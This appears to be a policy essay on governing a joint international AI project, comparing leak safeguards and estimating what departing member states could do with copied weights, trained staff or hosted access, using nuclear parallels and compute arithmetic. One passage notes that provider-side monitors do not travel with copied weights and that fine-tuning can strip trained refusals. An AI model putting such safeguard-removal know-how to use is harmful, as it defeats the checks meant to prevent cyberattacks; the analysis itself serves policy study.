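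| Licensed copy in each country | Small | Low for the country that gets a copy, higher for members that fear a leak |
| Split key | A delay when a new site loads the model | Low, and it may add trust |
| Enclaves | Some lost speed and harder fault-finding | Depends on trust in the chipmaker, which is probably American |
| Chip licences and kill switches | Small, unless a renewal fails during a run | High if one member controls them |
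| Compartments and vetting | High | High if nationality decides who sees what |
| Secrecy law | Moderate, because fewer people can check the work | Moderate, since each member must trust the others to enforce it |
| Project-owned intellectual property | Small | Depends on what a member may still use after it leaves |

The safest combination on this list would be a hosted model, a strictly compartmented staff and chips that need regular permission to run. In return for its money, a member would get answers from the model, votes and a share of the profits, but it would learn little and could lose its access within hours. Some governments might decide that a subscription from an American company would give them nearly the same.

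Belfield suggests the F-35 fighter as a model, because the allies that helped pay for it have limited access to its technology while the United States benefits most. Turkey helped fund the aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts, but the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system. The United States kept the jets built for Turkey, although Turkey says it had paid about $1.4 billion, but Turkey continued to develop its own fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024 with American engines. Britain reacted similarly when the United States cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946. By 1958 it had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the United States had agreed to resume cooperation. If an AI project withholds too much, its members may keep national programmes going as insurance, and those would train experts outside the project's control.

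Members will accept stricter terms if their alternatives are worse. Forethought argues that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, other countries would be largely shut out of control and benefits, so even a weak position inside a project could be attractive. But a project without the United States would have less to offer, and its members would probably demand more in return.

A project could make hosted access easier to accept by requiring a vote of the members before the host cut anyone off. It could also give each member the weights of older models on a fixed schedule, such as a year after training, so that every member had a model no host could switch off. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by less than a year, a member that left with these weights would gain little that it couldn't download. But if the project were several years ahead of everyone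 else, the weights would be worth far more, and the members would have to lengthen the delay or accept the risk.

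## What three kinds of departing member could use, and for how long

When a state leaves a joint AI project with something the other members can't recover, they can still try to outpace it. They will go on building better models, while the state's copy stays as it was on the day it left. How much this protects them depends on what the state kept and what it wants to do with it.

### How fast a frozen model falls behind

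Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch AI capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before that.

OpenAI's GPT-5 led the index with 150 points when it came out in August 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro had 155 by December, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. A week later, Zhipu released its open-weight GLM-5.2, which scored 152. If a state had left a project in August 2025 with a secret copy of a model as good as GPT-5, anyone could have downloaded a slightly better one ten months later.

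If the top score on the index rises 14 points a year, a model that starts level with the best trails by 42 points after three years. The top score hasn't yet risen that fast for three full years, but GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, was 32 points behind the leader by March 2026. A 42-point gap means that the best developers passed the old model's level three years earlier. It doesn't mean the old model is 42% worse, because the index has no natural zero.

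Models become outdated faster at some tasks than at others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out about ten weeks after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The newer model led by 69.9% to 65.5% on a programming test and by 64.9% to 29.8% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot.

Old models also come to cost more than newer ones for the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI released the two models less than three months apart. A state with a fixed number of chips and an old model would therefore get less work out of each chip than its former partners would.

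A bomb design from the 1950s has aged much less. AI Frontiers points out that owning even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon has enormous consequences for international politics. A 1950s bomber would struggle to get past modern air defences, but the bomb would still work.

### Abilities that a frozen model keeps

The index measures relative capability, or how a model compares with others. Absolute capability is what the model can do, and it doesn't shrink when someone releases a better one. A model that can write a working attack on a power company's software today can write the same attack in three years. The attack will still work unless someone has repaired the software.

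In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), for example, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

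OpenAI based the decision on several tests. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a private test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During this test Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

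OpenAI reported these results itself, and it obtained the benchmark scores with fewer restrictions than ordinary users face. But a state with its own copy of such a model would not face those restrictions either. OpenAI protects Astra partly by training it to refuse. In a set of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also watches some accounts more closely than others and uses programs that check requests and the model's reasoning. Those programs run on OpenAI's machines, so a copy of the weights would not include them. It would include the trained refusals, but fine-tuning can remove most of them.

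The danger from a frozen model of this kind falls as defences improve, and defenders can use AI too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved security customers can use, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Once Firefox's developers repair a flaw, an older model can no longer exploit it. The members of a joint project could also run the departing state's exact model against their own software and repair whatever it found. They might still miss some flaws, since the same model can find different ones each time it runs.

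OpenAI's threshold also depends on current defences, because it refers to "hardened" systems. If ordinary software becomes much harder to break, a model that was Critical in 2026 might not qualify in 2029, but a hospital still running 2026 software would remain vulnerable to it. The state could also use its copy heavily in the first few weeks, when it was most dangerous, and store the attacks for later. Each would work until someone happened to repair the flaw it relied on.

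Help with weapons probably loses its value more slowly than help with hacking. A software company can release a fix overnight, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop and then has to reach people, and advice on building a nuclear weapon would hardly go out of date at all. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi of OpenAI's safety report on the two models, quotes the company as placing both at its High level for biological and chemical capabilities.

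The review also reports that both models meet the Critical threshold for cyber. OpenAI had first announced this ability in its flagship that September, and Sol, the cheaper of the two models, had it before the end of the year. A frozen copy with this ability would soon stop being unusual, but it would remain just as dangerous to any system that nobody had repaired.

### A host state with the weights and a data centre

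Suppose three states leave the same joint project on the same day, when its newest model matches the best in the world. No such project exists, so this is inference. The first state seizes the project data centre it hosts, one of several, which has 62,500 H200 chips, as in the earlier example. Assume the weights there are readable, the chips need no outside permission to run, and the state has people who can operate the site but nobody who has trained a frontier model.

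On the first day, this state can do almost everything with the model that its former partners can. It can run more than 400,000 agents at once. If they all wrote at full speed, they would produce over a trillion tokens a day, and in two weeks they would produce about as much text as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. The state could save some of that text to train a later model, but that model would mostly learn what the old one already knew.

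After one year the model would trail the best models by about 14 points. It could still translate documents, write software and analyse intelligence as well as it did on the first day, which would be enough for many government jobs. But if open-weight models were still less than a year behind the leaders, other countries could download something at least as good. By then the chips might be worth more to the state than the weights, because the chips can run any model the state downloads.

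After three years the gap would be about 42 points. If the state could get a newer model, it would have little reason to use the old one for general work, but it might keep the copy for a few special purposes, such as attacking systems that nobody had updated. The data centre began with about 1/15 as many chips as the remaining members had. If their compute grew at the recent worldwide rate, that fraction would by then have fallen to about 1/240.

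Ukraine after 1991 is the closest nuclear parallel, because it had finished weapons on its soil that belonged to a larger project. But Moscow had the launch codes, so Ukraine resembles a host whose weights are still encrypted. Ukraine no longer had its warheads once it sent them to Russia, whereas a host could return every chip and keep a copy of the model. Ukraine's warheads were also as destructive in 1996 as in 1991.

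### A research partner with trained staff and recipes

The second state supplied many of the project's researchers. When it leaves, it gets back several dozen people who have trained frontier models, along with their code and notes. It has 10,000 chips of its own but never had a copy of the weights.

On the first day, a member that leaves without the weights has no model as good as the project's. It can download an open-weight model and adapt it, and its staff should be better at this than the host's staff. It could also try to rebuild the model its staff had just finished, and the cost of rebuilding it is a measure of what the missing weights are worth.

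Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the most in any run for which it has a figure. Suppose the project's model took the same amount, and that each of the state's chips does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second. That is slower than the speed assumed earlier, because a team working alone for the first time would probably waste more time. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run needs

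$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400} \approx 14.5 \text{ million chip-days}$$

The run takes 145 days on 100,000 chips and about four years on 10,000. Few states have 100,000 suitable chips. Abecassis and colleagues describe plans for five European "Gigafactories", each with at least that many by 2027. The run would take 20 months on the 24,000 processors of Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, if they ran at the same speed and did nothing else.

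The result is roughly in line with what xAI needed. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at 246 million chip-hours, or about 10 million chip-days, at a cost of $490 million. This is only a weak check, because Epoch based both estimates largely on xAI's vague public statements. At $2 per chip-hour, close to the price Epoch used, the state's run would cost about $690 million.

The state may use its chips less efficiently than this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases its estimates for two Chinese developers on about $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ to $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second per chip for the main stage of training, and less for reinforcement learning. Those developers' chips had slower connections than the H100. At the bottom of that range, the run would need 39 million chip-days, or more than ten years on 10,000 chips.

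The size of the run is uncertain too. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and a run that size would cut the work by 70%. But a project that trained its model in late 2026 or later might well use more than Grok 4 did. After GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with its next flagship.

The recipes help because they let the state skip experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 12.3% of spending on research compute at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. At MiniMax's proportion, the state would spend another $2.4 billion on experiments and other work in addition to its $690 million run. At OpenAI's, it would spend another $6.5 billion. Followers might generally spend a larger share on final runs because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax fits this pattern but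 Zhipu doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Four years is too long to wait for an old model, but the state could shorten the run by starting later if better methods keep reducing the compute needed. Suppose it begins two years after it leaves and still has only 10,000 chips. Under the range of estimates given earlier, the run would take about 160 days if the compute requirement has fallen threefold each year, 40 days if sixfold and 6 days if sixteenfold. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost would drop from $690 million to about $77 million, $19 million or $2.7 million respectively.

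We can also work out the best time to start. If the state waits $s$ years and can't adopt new methods once the run has begun, it finishes

$$s + \frac{3.96}{g^{s}}$$

years after leaving, where $g$ is the factor by which the requirement falls each year and 3.96 is the length of the run in years if it starts at once. At threefold gains, the state does best to wait 16 months, and it finishes 27 months after leaving. At sixfold it finishes after 20 months, and at sixteenfold after 15. In the meantime it could use the chips to run downloaded models and test its methods, so the wait would not be wasted. After one year, though, it would still have no model of its own at the project's level unless it had found far more chips.

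The calculation assumes that the efficiency gains reach the departing state. Epoch AI estimates such gains by comparing leading models' capabilities with their training compute, so it measures progress across the field. A state that had lost touch with other developers might progress much more slowly. The calculation also assumes that the recipes are complete, that no training run fails and that the chips last.

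Even a successful rebuild would only return the state to the project's level on the day it left. A sensible research team would probably use the chips for something better. Suppose it spends the whole third year on one large run, using methods two years newer than the project's. If methods improve threefold a year, the run is equivalent to about 2.3 times the compute of the original model, counting better methods as extra compute. At sixfold a year it is equivalent to about 9 times as much, and at sixteenfold about 65 times.

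Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on Epoch's index. If a 2.7-fold increase in compute adds the same amount, the state's new model would score roughly 5, 14 or 27 points above its old one. By then, the best model in the world would score 42 points above that old model. The estimate for the state is optimistic because it assumes that no chips are used for experiments that year.

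Britain after 1946 is the obvious nuclear parallel to the research partner, since several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and it had no American weapons or fissile material. Both had to supply a missing physical input, but Britain could make its own plutonium, while the research partner would have to buy or rent its chips. Britain could also get most of what it wanted without keeping up with American weapons design. The bomb it tested in 1952 started from a seven-year-old design and still made it a nuclear power, whereas a state that rebuilt a seven-year-old AI model would gain very little.

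### A funder with hosted access

The third state paid for part of the project and used the model over the internet. It has neither the weights nor experienced developers, and it owns few chips. Its access ends on the day it leaves, unless the contract gives it a notice period. It then has to move its ministries to another model.

The departing member still has everything the model made for it. If agents wrote the software for its tax office, that software keeps working. If it used the model to find and repair flaws in its networks, the repairs stay in place. It may also have saved millions of answers, which it could use to fine-tune an open-weight model for the jobs its officials do most often. The remaining members can't recall any of this.

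The funder could probably also buy access from a company. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI. If 100,000 officials each used 10,000 output tokens per working day, that would cost $40,000 a day, or about $10 million a year. OpenAI also charges for the text the model reads, which could add several times as much for agents that work through long files. Most governments could still afford it. Unlike the host, the funder would get a newer model whenever the company released one.

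A departing state would have more trouble replacing the most sensitive abilities. GPT-6 Cyber is only for approved customers, and Anthropic makes organisations apply for versions of its models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. A state just expelled from an allied project might not pass the checks. Open-weight models come with conditions too. Abecassis and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military uses, and they advise governments not to base defence planning on software whose owner can withdraw permission. A state could ignore the licence of a model it had already downloaded, but its companies might not be able to.

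After a year, the funder might have a downloaded model that did its routine work about as well as the project's model had. After three years, its saved answers would come from a system 42 points behind the best, and newer models' answers would be better for training. By then it would be an ordinary customer of the AI industry, with no particular advantage from its years in the project except the work already done.

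Libya is a reasonable nuclear comparison because, like the funder, it had money but few experts, and when supplies stopped it had very little it could use. Unlike Libya, though, the funder had a working product for years before it lost access, and it can go to another supplier the same week. Libya could not easily find a second seller of nuclear weapons technology.

### What decides the order

The table leaves out newer models that the states might download or rent, so it shows only what each state could do with its own resources and whatever it took from the project. The research partner has 10,000 chips, and better methods cut the compute it needs by a factor of 3 to 16 each year.

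| Departing member | First day | After one year | After three years | Closest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state with weights and 62,500 chips | 1st: level with the best | 1st: 14 points behind | 2nd: 42 points behind, but still able to attack unrepaired systems | Ukraine, if it had held the launch codes |
| Research partner with staff and recipes | 2nd: no model at the project's level | 2nd: preparing or running its own training | 1st: 15 to 37 points behind with a new model | Britain after 1946 |
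| Funder with hosted access only | 3rd: finished work and saved answers | 3rd: the same | 3rd: finished work, and saved answers that are out of date | Libya |

The research partner overtakes the host, which has the model it took on departure day, only if better methods reach the partner quickly enough. With 10,000 chips, the partner can match that model within three years if the compute it needs falls at least 1.9-fold a year. The lowest estimate for the field is faster than that, at threefold a year. But if the original model required ten times as much compute, the partner would need more than four years even at threefold gains, and almost three at sixfold.

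The order also depends on the host being unable to train a good model itself. The host has more than six times as many chips as the research partner. If it hired a few experienced people, or if its copy of the model could make up for most of the missing experts, it could run a larger version of the partner's third-year training and stay ahead throughout.

If open-weight models stay within a year of the frontier, then after three years each of these states could download one about 28 points better than the model it had left behind. That is slightly better than anything the research partner could train on its own 10,000 chips, even at sixteenfold gains. The three states would then differ mainly in how many chips they had to run the downloaded model and how well their people could adapt it. The host would probably have the most chips, and the research partner's people would probably be best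 at adapting the model. The funder could rent chips and hire help.

Abecassis and colleagues expect that as models become more dangerous, security agencies will press developers not to release their weights openly. If developers also stopped publishing their methods, the research partner would lose much of the outside help it needed to catch up. The host's frozen copy could then be the best model outside the project and the few other leading developers for several years.
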